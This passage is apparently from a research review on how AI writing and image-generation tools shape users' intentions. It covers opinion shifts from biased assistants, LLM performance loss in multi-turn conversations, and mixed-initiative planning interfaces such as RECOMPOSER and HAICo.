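The second experiment had 1,097 participants, used GPT-4 and covered four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers compared each participant's views after writing with those measured weeks earlier. People who used the biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's views did not change. Most users thought the assistant was balanced and denied that it had influenced them. The researchers tried warning them beforehand and telling them afterwards, but "nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one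 of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers measured only short-term effects and deliberately made the assistants one-sided, so ordinary writing tools may have less influence.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,500 people whether social media is good for society. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant.

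Bhat and colleagues later analysed 1,291 of these sessions to see how the influence worked. Writers with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, partly because they spent time reading suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by about four, or by 1.65 when the researchers counted only the words people had written themselves.

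These figures probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continued what people had already written. Someone who had started a sentence about addiction would tend to get suggestions about addiction, and would probably have written more about it anyway. The comparison between assistants is stronger evidence, because people were randomly assigned to them. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

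The interviewed writers mostly felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant offered. One writer had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, then accepted a series of suggestions criticizing it because they "weren't wrong".

### Discovering an intent or settling for less

People also change their minds for good reasons, and looking at options is a normal way to find out what one wants. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which tone. One draft seems too emotional and the next too distant. After several more turns, the user realises that the essay should reveal something personal but be emotionally restrained. A clarifying question at the start wouldn't have helped, because the user had no answer yet.

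Kim and colleagues describe this process formally. In a simplified notation, let $W_t$ be the requirements a user has formed by turn $t$, and let $P_t$ be the more specific ones that the user would adopt if they came up. Let $S_t$ be all the requirements that the system's response asks about or shows an example of. The user then adopts whatever $P_t$ and $S_t$ have in common:

$$W_{t+1} = W_t \cup (P_t \cap S_t)$$

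Someone who wants a poem about "an animal" might see one about a dog and realise that they want the poem to be about a pet, and later that the pet should be a cat.

The masking claim doesn't apply to writers who haven't yet formed an intent, because the system had no intent to miss. If a writer had no destination in mind, saw a zoo in a suggestion and liked it, choosing the zoo was a legitimate way to form an intent. Participants in *Choice Over Control* may have preferred several suggestions largely because they were using them this way, since they were writing short texts on topics they had only just chosen. One participant who usually knew what to say found the suggestions distracting.

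However, the formula assumes that the user was already disposed towards everything in $P_t$, so the system can reveal a preference but can't create one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may instead construct their intents from whatever the system offers, which would give the system more influence. The experiments with biased assistants fit this description better, because people's opinions shifted towards the side the researchers had chosen.

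Kim and colleagues also tested their approach with 75 people, who each wrote with one of three models. Of those who used the model trained to help people discover their intent, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model. With about 25 people per group, that is a difference of one person. In only four of the 75 conversations did someone genuinely reverse a preference, which suggests that people's wishes usually narrow rather than change direction. But people who settle for less don't reverse a preference either, so this count can't show whether participants discovered what they wanted or settled for less.

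Researchers could test whether writers come to prefer the suggestions they accept or merely settle for them. They would record what writers wanted before seeing any suggestions, then end the session by offering a version of that original idea that was as well written as the accepted text and took no extra effort to use. For example, a writer who wanted a train scene but accepted one set in a zoo would switch to a good train scene if they had settled for the zoo because the suggested train scenes were poor, and would keep the zoo if they had come to prefer it.

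*Borrowed or kept?*, an experiment on reasoning with and without AI, shows how to obtain the initial record. Participants in one group had to submit their position and an outline of three to five points before the AI panel appeared. But writing an outline may itself make an intent firmer. Williams-Ceci's group largely avoided this problem by asking about attitudes weeks in advance, which is easier to do for opinions than for stories people haven't invented yet.

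A writer whom the assistant had persuaded would also keep the zoo. To test whether the assistant persuades writers or helps them discover what they already want, researchers would have to show randomly chosen options to writers who started with similar outlines. If most writers ended up happy with whatever they saw, the options would have created much of the preference. If they rejected other options and accepted similar ones when those appeared, the preference probably already existed.

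People may be less settled on a choice than they seem, even moments after making it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers. In 200 trials, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and some praised details of the answer they had rejected. Writers probably know their own sentences better than these participants knew a chatbot's answers to a stranger. Still, a writer's response to a single offer of the train scene could be partly accidental, so it would be worth repeating the offer on another day.

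## Correcting a chatbot over several turns, or starting again

People often give a chatbot a rough request, then steer it towards what they want by adding details once they have seen the reply. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that language models do much worse when a request is spread over several messages than when it is given in one. They advise users to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong, so trying again can work better than correcting.

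### A request in instalments

The researchers took requests from existing tests and cut each into *shards*, short messages that together contain the same information. One request is an arithmetic problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The others give the opponent, the rate, the target and the melting. The answer is five hours, because Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour after melting. A chatbot that answers before it receives the shard about melting will probably say three hours.

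Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It sent at most one shard per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation best, so if the chatbot asked about Jay's speed, it would usually get the shard with his rate next. The chatbot had no warning that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the chatbot answered correctly or no shards were left.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The study simulated more than 200,000 conversations, using about 600 requests, 15 models and ten runs of each request. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces, by 39% on average.

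The wording of the shards explains little of this. When the models received all the shards as a bulleted list in one message, they kept 95% of their original performance. Scoring doesn't explain it either, because requests given in pieces scored lower even with a built-in best-of-n. According to the 2026 conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, each conversation received the score of its best answer, so a model could make several attempts at a request given in pieces but only one at a complete request.

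Spreading a task over several turns seems to do no harm when users can complete the task bit by bit. In a small extra test, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document as well when they received its sentences two at a time as when they received them all together. Later sentences seldom required changes to the translation of earlier ones, whereas the detail about melting snowballs changes the whole answer in Jay's example.

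### Aptitude and unreliability

Because the researchers ran every request ten times, they could separate a model's good runs from its bad ones. If $S$ is the set of scores for one request, they define

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. $A$ is the model's *aptitude*, its score when things go well. $U$ is its *unreliability*, the distance between its good and bad runs.

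Suppose a chatbot writes the host's party invitation eleven times from a complete request and eleven times from details given one at a time, and a judge scores each draft out of 100. In each set of eleven scores, the 10th percentile is the second lowest and the 90th is the second highest.

| Request | Scores (invented) | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 68, 70, 74, 76, 78, 80, 82, 84, 86, 90, 92 | 80 | 90 | 90 − 70 = 20 |
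| In pieces | 15, 20, 28, 35, 44, 52, 60, 68, 76, 80, 83 | 51 | 80 | 80 − 20 = 60 |

The average draft scores 29 points lower, but a host who kept only the best draft would see the score fall from 92 to 83 and might hardly notice.

The real results have the same shape. These are averages over the 15 models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Complete request | In pieces | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs (90th percentile) | 76.2 | 64.5 | −11.7 |
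| Average | 66.5 | 39.6 | −26.9 |
| Bad runs (10th percentile) | 52.7 | 14.6 | −38.1 |
| Unreliability | 23.5 | 49.9 | +26.4 |

Bad runs lost 38 points, about 12 from the lower best case and 26 from the wider spread. Someone who compared only the good runs would see the 12 points and miss the rest, as the masking claim predicts. Even a user who repeated the whole piecemeal conversation ten times and kept one of the best results would score about 65, slightly below the average for sending the complete request once.

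However, as with pass@k, a model can score high on aptitude while succeeding only occasionally. Four of the six tasks mark answers as either right or wrong, and two successes in ten runs are enough for an aptitude of 100 on those tasks. If a model's chance of solving each request fell from 100% to 50%, it would still get at least two successes in ten about 99% of the time. Its aptitude would barely change, and nearly all the loss would appear as unreliability. So the small drop in aptitude shows that the models could still produce good answers, but not that they understood piecemeal requests nearly as well.

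Splitting 31 fairly complex requests into just two shards each lowered GPT-4o's 90th percentile score from 100 to 87 and its 10th percentile score from 81 to 38. Setting the temperature to zero, which reduces the randomness of the model's replies, cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on complete requests but left it at around 30 on piecemeal ones. Laban and colleagues suggest that even one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

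### Early guesses that stay in the conversation

The researchers looked through the conversations for causes. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, models that first gave a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation scored 31 on average, compared with 64 for those that waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess what the user hasn't yet specified, and the models tended to build on that early answer when new details arrived instead of discarding it. Their answers grew longer as a result, and even correct programs were 27% longer than correct ones written from a complete request.

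The models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. When they updated a summary for the eighth time, 20% of their citations were to documents from the latest turn and 8% were to documents from the second or third turn. On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored better than those with the longest.

These are correlations, and the one about early answers may be partly an artifact of measurement. A correct answer ended the conversation, so if the researchers measured progress by the turns that actually took place, a correct first answer would always fall in the last turn.

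Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the explanation by replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". They kept everything the user had written and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers (51%). It also made 195 of 1,329 correct answers wrong (15%), so the earlier replies must have contained useful work as well as bad guesses. Removing them helped most with software commands but made programs worse on average.

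Any second attempt might have fixed some of those failures. To check, Li and colleagues regenerated the final answer in 40 selected conversations with the model Qwen3-14B, both with the history unchanged and with the model's earlier replies removed. Answers written without the earlier replies scored 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain would probably be smaller across all conversations, but it shows that a model's earlier replies can make its later answers worse in a way that regenerating the final answer does not fix.

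They also replaced one reply at a time, and in 48% of 157 failed conversations, at least one such edit led to a correct answer. Each conversation had about six replies to edit, so that figure is itself a best-of-n result. The average gain over unedited reruns of the same conversations was only 0.08.

### Restarting with or without the clarifications

When a chatbot goes wrong, users can try again in several ways, which differ in the text the model receives. The scores are averages over four tasks from Laban and colleagues, who did not test the options marked with a dash.

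| What the user does | User's clarifications | Model's earlier guesses | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on adding details | Scattered | Present | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Regenerates the last reply | Scattered | Present | – | – |
| Restates everything in the same chat | Together | Present | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Opens a new chat with the first message only | Missing | Absent | – | – |
| Opens a new chat with the complete list | Together | Absent | 84.4 | 90.9 |

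Restating everything in the same chat recovered about half of the drop in the models' scores. Giving the same information in a new chat raised scores by another 14 to 18 points, so the old conversation was lowering them even when the full request was in one place. Repeating all the earlier details at every turn helped less, with scores of 61.8 and 65.3.

The researchers advise users to try again in a new conversation if time allows, after first putting all their requirements into one message. To write that message, users can ask the chatbot to gather everything they have told it so far.

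Regenerating the last reply is resampling from a context that still contains the wrong guesses. Starting a new chat with the original first message is also resampling, and it discards whatever the user has clarified since. Starting with a single request that includes those clarifications is steering, because the new prompt makes different answers likely. The user may have learned what to include only by seeing what went wrong the first time.

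If the new chat succeeds, it shows that the model can act on a complete request, but it is no evidence that the model responds well to correction. An evaluator who looked only at the final chat would see a system that got everything right on the first try, and would not see the abandoned conversation or the work the user did to sum it up.

### Whether the fault lies in interpretation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall but reject the explanation. They argue that an early guess is a sensible response from a model trained to be helpful, since users expect a provisional answer more than a string of questions. The problem arises afterwards, because the simulated users never objected to a false assumption and just supplied the next detail, which the model could take as approval.

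They express this by splitting the model's behaviour into two steps. Let $C$ be the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intent and $R$ a response. Then

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

$P(I \mid C)$ is the probability that the model reads the conversation as expressing intent $I$, and $P(R \mid I)$ is the probability that it gives response $R$ to that intent. If a model solves 95% of the requests it understands but understands only half the conversations, it succeeds about 48% of the time, not counting lucky answers. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss comes from misreading the intent, and that models respond as well as ever to the intent they infer.

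Their remedy is to place another model, which they call the Mediator, between the user and the chatbot. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, and the chatbot answers that request. The Mediator follows a short list of rules, which a further model derived by comparing failed piecemeal conversations with complete versions of the same requests, using five examples per task. One rule is to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the chatbot's replies.

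| Model | Complete request | In pieces | In pieces, with rewriting | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

How much the rewriting helps depends on how it is done. With GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation raised the score only from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory tool that stored facts about the user raised it to 56.5. Users who ask a chatbot to consolidate their requirements therefore have reason to check the list before pasting it into a new chat.

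The recovery supports the claim that the models can do the tasks, although the bulleted lists had already shown this. The evidence about passive users is weaker. According to the conference version, when the user restated everything in the same chat, the final message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. The models still did clearly worse than in a new chat, so one explicit correction at the end was not enough. A person who objected as soon as a wrong guess appeared might have more success.

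Liu and colleagues also argue that bigger models and better training can't close the gap on their own, because people leave out information that no model could recover. That is surely true of some real conversations, but in this benchmark the user states every requirement by the last turn unless the model succeeds earlier. A model could in principle learn to put those statements together.

### Training models to ask and to wait

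Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried to teach it to five models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, the models practised on arithmetic problems split into pieces. The training examples showed a model holding off while details were missing, asking for a specific detail once it was clear what was needed, and answering only at the end.

This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 44.7% to 55.6% on problems revealed piece by piece. The same model scored 71.5% when given all the pieces in one message, so learning to ask and wait closed about two-fifths of the gap. This stage also left models too inclined to delay answering.

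In the second stage, one copy of the model received the whole problem in a single message, while the copy being trained received it as a conversation that included its own earlier replies. The training adjusted the second copy until its probabilities for each word of the final answer were close to the first copy's. Accuracy on piecemeal problems rose to 71.7%, as high as on problems given in a single message. Across the five models, the two stages together closed 75% to 100% of the gap in arithmetic. Four of the five also used 17% to 33% fewer tokens per conversation, because they no longer wrote long answers based on guesses.

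These gains came without any record of a particular user's habits, which counts against the view that training can't solve the problem. Instructions alone did much less. Chen and colleagues tried four methods that left the model unchanged, such as a rule to wait for all the information, and these helped little or made things worse. Laban and colleagues gained only about 1% from warning models that details would come gradually.

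The training and test conversations had the same artificial form, with a cooperative user who never changed their mind. In a preliminary test where the user stated false values and corrected them later, the trained Llama model did about as well as before. After a little further training, the models also improved greatly on database queries and software commands. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to reward both correct answers and holding back from answering. Neither method shows how many questions a real user will put up with.

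### Results for newer models

The models in the original study are now old. The committee that gave the study an award at ICLR, a machine learning conference, discussed this but considered the conclusions still relevant (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average performance loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

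Li and colleagues used the same set of requests and found that scores were lower in conversation than on complete requests, by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok scored highest on complete requests but lost more than Luna in conversation, so users can't tell from a ranking based on single messages which model will take correction best.

Real users also change their minds. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) built conversations in which the user reveals details, revises them (New York becomes Brooklyn) or moves on to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking it). Each conversation ends with the original request from an existing test, so that test's answer key still applies. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT 5.5 solved when each kind of change happened twice.

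| | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web-style search | Software bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Details revealed gradually | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

GPT 5.5 handles gradual details and revisions almost perfectly on arithmetic, where the older models did badly, but it still lost 19 points on search when details came gradually. Each column covers only 50 to 200 problems, so small differences may be due to chance. Some of the worst results for other models also have mundane causes. GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero on software bugs when all three changes occurred, largely because it used up the 100 tool calls allowed per turn.

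*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that in some systems that look up documents before answering, much of the loss appears as soon as the question becomes a set of conversational clues, even if all the clues arrive in one message. Pasting a list of clues into a new chat would not recover that part of the loss, so users may need to rewrite the clues as a proper question.

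Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1, after each turn of the arithmetic conversations, to state what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time when the user had revealed two details, but only 82% after two changes of task. Much of the difficulty with switching tasks therefore seems to be one of interpretation, as Liu's group would expect. Supplying the correct interpretation, by restating everything the user currently wanted in each message, raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries after a change of task from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% for a complete request in a new chat. With 100 questions, the remaining five-point gap could be due to chance or to the earlier task still being in the conversation.

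## Plans that users can edit before the image is made

A user who starts a new chat with every requirement in one message is writing a plan, but only after the chatbot has acted on a bad guess. Some systems write a plan themselves and let the user correct it before they generate anything. These are *mixed-initiative systems*, in which both the user and the machine can propose, ask, act and correct.

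The idea is older than generative AI. In the 1990s, some designers wanted software agents that would act for people, while others wanted better tools for people to operate directly. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed combining the two and worked out when software should act on a guess about what the user wants, ask the user, or do nothing.

### Acting, asking and waiting

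Horvitz's test case was Lookout, a program that analysed each email a user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. If the probability was high, Lookout opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit. If it was medium, Lookout asked the user first, and if it was low, Lookout did nothing.

Let $G$ mean that the user has a certain goal, and $A$ that the system acts on it. The system may act or not, and the user may have the goal or not, so there are four outcomes. Each has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1. If $p$ is the probability of $G$ given the evidence, the expected utilities are

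$$EU(A) = p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G)$$

$$EU(\neg A) = p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

Setting the two equal and solving for $p$ gives the threshold above which acting is better:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G)-u(A,\neg G)]+[u(A,G)-u(\neg A,G)]}$$

The numerator is the harm of acting on a goal the user doesn't have. The denominator is that harm plus the benefit of acting on a goal the user does have. If harm and benefit are equal, the system should act when the user is more likely than not to have the goal. If the harm is three times the benefit, it should act only when that probability is above 75%.

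Suppose the host asks for "a fox in a rowing boat for a party invitation" and says nothing about text. The system could keep a corner empty for the date and address, fill the whole frame as it normally would, or ask which the host prefers. The utilities below are invented.

| | Host wants space for text | Host doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a corner empty | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Fill the frame as usual | 0.4 | 1.0 |
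| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The harm of an unwanted gap is 0.8 and the benefit of a wanted one is 0.6, so a system that can't ask should leave the gap only if the probability that the host wants it is above 0.8/1.4, or 57%. Asking takes the host a little effort but leads to the right picture either way. It is better than filling the frame when the probability is above 17%, and better than leaving the gap without asking when the probability is below 87.5%, so the system should ask between those two values.

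The range in which asking is best depends on how much questions and mistakes lower the host's utility. If answering lowered it by 0.25 instead of 0.1, asking would be best only between 42% and 69%, and above about 0.34 it would never be best. If the host could easily undo an unwanted gap, so that the gap's utility rose to 0.8, the system should act without asking from 50%. The calculation also treats one goal at a time, but an invitation involves many, and a host who doesn't mind one question may well mind being asked many.

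One of Horvitz's twelve principles is that a system uncertain about the user's goal should do less, but do it correctly. When Lookout couldn't determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An image generator that goes straight from a request to a finished picture does the opposite, because it has to settle every detail, including those it has no evidence about.

### From a request to an editable plan

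*RECOMPOSER* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans a picture before making it. A language model writes the plan. It looks for choices the request leaves open, asks the user about some of them and lists what it will otherwise assume. For the host's request, it might ask what text to put on the invitation and list a cartoon style and a daytime scene as assumptions. The host can answer, correct an assumption or ignore the question.

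The planner then divides the picture into elements, each with its own editor. There are ten kinds, and the planner includes only those that suit the task, such as lighting for a realistic scene but not for a flat poster. Users can add or remove elements, and they set how strictly the image model should follow each one. "Guide" is a loose direction, "strong" allows small departures, "locked" asks for the closest possible match, and "none" leaves the element out. The host's plan might look like this:

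| Element | How users can edit it | The host's choice | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Describe it or supply a picture | A fox in a rowing boat | Strong |
| Composition | Drag and resize areas, or sketch | Boat low on the left, upper right empty | Locked |
| Palette | Change swatches, or take colours from a picture | Navy, cream and orange from an old card | Locked |
| Style | Describe it or supply a picture | Cartoon | Guide |

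A host who wants the picture to feel "softer", but doesn't know which elements to change, can tell the planner. It proposes changes to several at once, perhaps the palette and the style, for the host to review.

When the host presses "Generate", the program combines the elements into a single prompt. The prompt contains colour codes, the coordinates of each area, and preview pictures with instructions on how to use them. For example, the image model should copy the fox from the subject preview but not its background. The prompt also gives an order of priority for elements that conflict: locked, then strong, then guide.

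A plan makes it easier to tell why a picture is wrong. If the sky comes out pink and the plan contains a sunset, the planner misinterpreted the user's request or filled in a missing detail badly. If the plan specifies a navy sky, the image model failed to follow it. Someone who only presses "generate again" sees a pink sky in both cases, without seeing which step failed.

### Why separate elements still affect one another

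The host edits the elements separately, but one model draws them all at once. Every part of the picture has a colour, a position and a texture, so a change to one element can affect the others. A watercolour style blends navy and cream into a grey-blue that isn't in the palette. A larger fox leaves less room for the address, and an orange fox against an orange sky is hard to see. Changing one element changes the prompt, so the model redraws the whole picture. The preview of the fox helps keep the fox the same but doesn't guarantee it.

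The influence settings have a similar limit. "Locked" reaches the image model as words in the prompt, so it is a firm request that the model can still fail to follow.

Editing by chat has the same problem and offers no previews. Li and colleagues show a conversation in which Gemini drew an infographic for a museum entrance as a corridor of panels. When asked for a circular layout, it kept the corridor and added circles as decoration. When asked for a grid, it rearranged the panels but also changed their contents, labels and colours.

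They also tested whether turning a request into a plan and back into a prompt makes the pictures worse. They ran RECOMPOSER without a user, so it accepted all its own assumptions, and compared its pictures with those the same image model made from the original prompts. On one benchmark the scores were nearly identical (0.884 and 0.883). On a harder one, the plan lowered the score from 60.2 to 56.9 out of 100.

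Much of the loss came from text. Among pictures that the automated judge assessed for accurate text, the share that failed rose from 23% to 46%. Placeholder words from the preview pictures often ended up in the final image. The failure rate for how the parts of a picture relate to one another also rose, from 17% to 25%. Li and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on performance, because a user would normally enter the text and adjust the layout. But the test shows that a plan can introduce its own errors, and that the model doesn't always keep the elements apart.

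### Eight professionals with their own work

The user study involved eight people from the researchers' organisation, including designers, an engineer, an account manager and a marketing manager. Each brought a task from their own job, such as making stickers for a messaging app, frames for an animation storyboard or a picture for staff training. In a session of about an hour, they worked on the task with both RECOMPOSER and a chat interface, in varying order.

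None of them had been using image generators for finished work. Four used the generators for early ideas and did the rest by hand. They needed approved fonts, exact colours and a consistent look across a series, and one said that "dialing in that last 10% is so difficult".

The chat interface also changed what people were aiming for. The marketing manager began by describing a clay style that would match the company's other graphics, but forgot to put it in the prompt. The model chose a different style, and the manager didn't correct it for the rest of the session. When the researchers pointed this out, the manager was surprised and tried to change the style. The account manager hadn't decided how the people in the training picture should look, and ended up "just reacting" to what the model had drawn.

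An evaluator who asked either of them whether they were happy with the last picture might have recorded a success. The masking claim is about people who reject bad results until they get a good one, but these two had partly stopped comparing the results with what they wanted.

With RECOMPOSER, six of the eight participants used the planner to review and correct assumptions before generating a picture. They didn't want to decide everything. The engineer, for example, answered questions about the audience firmly but left the colours to the model. Seven participants adjusted the influence settings, and six said they would like to use the system at work. Those who made animations or three-dimensional work wanted elements the system didn't have, such as camera angle and shot order.

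Participants made 11.4 edits on average with RECOMPOSER and 4.8 in the chat. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that people kept refining their pictures instead of getting stuck, which fits the participants' comments. Two had to restart their chats because the model stopped making the changes they asked for. But people would also make more edits with a tool that needed more correction. Nobody compared the final pictures with the briefs, even though these were real assignments with checkable requirements.

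### Separating exploration from refinement

Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of plan in *Exploration vs. Fixation*. Their system, HAICo, has one mode for finding an idea and another for refining a picture, and users can switch between them.

In the first mode, the user describes a task and gets a grid of ideas, each with a title, a small picture and a short description. The system prompts the language model to draw on distant subjects such as mythology, history and internet culture. For a poster about spending less time on phones, it suggested a cow from a well-known joke about interruptions. In the second mode, the user asks for a change, and the system breaks the request into named choices with menus. To change the cow, the user might choose between a mascot, a coach and a tour guide.

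Twenty-four people, mostly from computer science, each made posters with HAICo and with ChatGPT. Both systems used the same image models. Five raters scored each poster from 1 to 5 without knowing which system had produced it.

| | HAICo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.22 | 2.41 |
| Variety among one person's posters (average distance between images) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Distinct ideas tried | 2.88 | 2.04 |
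| Requests for changes per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The posters were more original, but they did not differ significantly in usefulness, meaning how well a poster would promote the behaviour.

The grid of ideas is a form of best-of-n sampling, done at a stage when each sample requires only a title and a thumbnail. It works better than plain resampling would because the ideas differ more. When Wen and colleagues gave a model the participants' opening requests, the instruction to connect distant subjects produced more varied ideas than an instruction to be creative and diverse. The gain in novelty may therefore come largely from the suggestions rather than from greater control. The study compared whole systems, so it can't separate the two effects.

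The menus provide better evidence about intent. HAICo preselects the options it rates as closest to the user's request, and a system without menus would presumably have applied similar choices without showing them. Participants changed at least one of these defaults in 75% of refinements. Sometimes the default must have missed what they meant, and sometimes an alternative gave them a new idea, as seven of them reported. Either way, users who could see alternatives seldom accepted the system's first interpretation unchanged.

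Participants disagreed about whether HAICo gave them control. Two felt less agency with it because they were choosing among its ideas rather than creating their own. Two others felt more in control than with ChatGPT because the menus let them direct the details. Four said the new image didn't always reflect the options they had picked. Ten complained that ChatGPT's changes were unpredictable, but five thought it was still useful for someone who already had a clear idea.

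### When each attempt takes ten minutes

Generating again is attractive partly because it is usually quick. In *From Prompts to Worlds*, Pyae (2026) studied a slower system. Twenty-four people used Marble, a commercial system that turns descriptions into three-dimensional environments users can move around in. Each world took about 8 to 16 minutes to generate, so seven attempts would take about one to two hours. Marble also accepts other kinds of input, but Pyae limited participants to text.

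Participants had little trouble conveying a theme or a mood, such as a family Christmas or a beach at sunset. Layout, scale and quantity were much harder to convey. One person asked for a single table and three people on a sofa at night, and the result did not reliably match the request. Most participants didn't try to specify where objects should go. When they revised a prompt, they usually added more objects or a time of day.

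Several participants concluded that small adjustments didn't work and started over with a new prompt. One saw no change between the first and second worlds despite adding details, then wrote a new prompt for the third and "got exactly as he wanted". Rewriting discards whatever worked in the previous world, and his success may have come from sampling again rather than from the new wording.

Pyae blames the breakdowns on the system rather than on a lack of ideas or motivation. People couldn't find the button for revising a prompt, couldn't tell whether the system was still working, or ran out of credits. By Horvitz's reasoning, a system this slow should check with users more often, because a wrong guess wastes ten minutes of their time instead of a few seconds. A floor plan that users could correct before generation would address the part of their intent that they conveyed least well in words.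 Pyae recommends visual guides for layout and scale, and a way to regenerate only part of a world. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much these would help.

### What people ask for

In *Exploring the Design Space of Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity Systems*, Lin, Ehsan and colleagues (2023) removed features from a story-writing tool to find out which ones people missed. The 185 participants had to produce a ten-line story that began with business, ended with sport and mentioned soccer. Each used the full tool and one of six reduced versions, then said which was better in several respects. The table gives the share who preferred the full tool, so a higher figure means more people missed the removed features.

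| Missing from the reduced version | Easier to express goals | Better for achieving the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions started by the user | 74% | 71% |
| Suggestions started by the system | 47% | 41% |
| Tools for adding new content | 78% | 81% |
| Tools for commenting on existing text | 57% | 57% |
| Tools for single lines | 63% | 59% |
| Tools for larger parts of the story | 55% | 48% |

People clearly missed being able to give instructions and add content. They hardly missed the system's suggestions, but these were poor. The tool suggested topics by choosing at random between "business" and "sports", and it took its writing tips from a fixed list. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people would miss suggestions from a planner that notices forgotten details. Each comparison also involved only about 30 people.

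In their comments, participants said they wanted to guide the story and have the tool respond to feedback. They also wanted what Lin and colleagues call *scrutability*, the ability to probe the system and find out how it works. One wanted to understand how the tool checked whether a sentence fitted a topic. RECOMPOSER's list of assumptions partly meets this wish by showing how the planner has interpreted the request, though not why.

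Most participants (62%) also thought the full tool gave better responses to the same type of request, although the underlying models were the same. Lin and colleagues suggest that the full tool led to better drafts, which were easier to improve. Having more control may also have made the same responses seem better.

### Closeness to a goal and the experience of reaching it

These studies mostly relied on people's reports of how the work felt. Only *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* measured how close pictures came to a known target, and it used simulated users for that part of the research. A language model answered the system's visual questions as if it were a person with a reference picture or a design brief in mind.

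| Study | Goal | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation*, simulated users | A reference picture or brief | Similarity to the reference |
| *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation*, 128 people | Their own idea | Their ratings of the match, and workload |
| Li and colleagues, benchmarks | A written prompt | Automated scores, with no user |
| Li and colleagues, 8 people | A task from work | Edits and comments |
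| Wen and colleagues, 24 people | A poster with a set message | Novelty, variety, usefulness, requests and users' ratings |
| Pyae, 24 people | Any world they liked | Usability, engagement and sense of presence |
| Lin and colleagues, 185 people | A story with three requirements | Preferences between tools |

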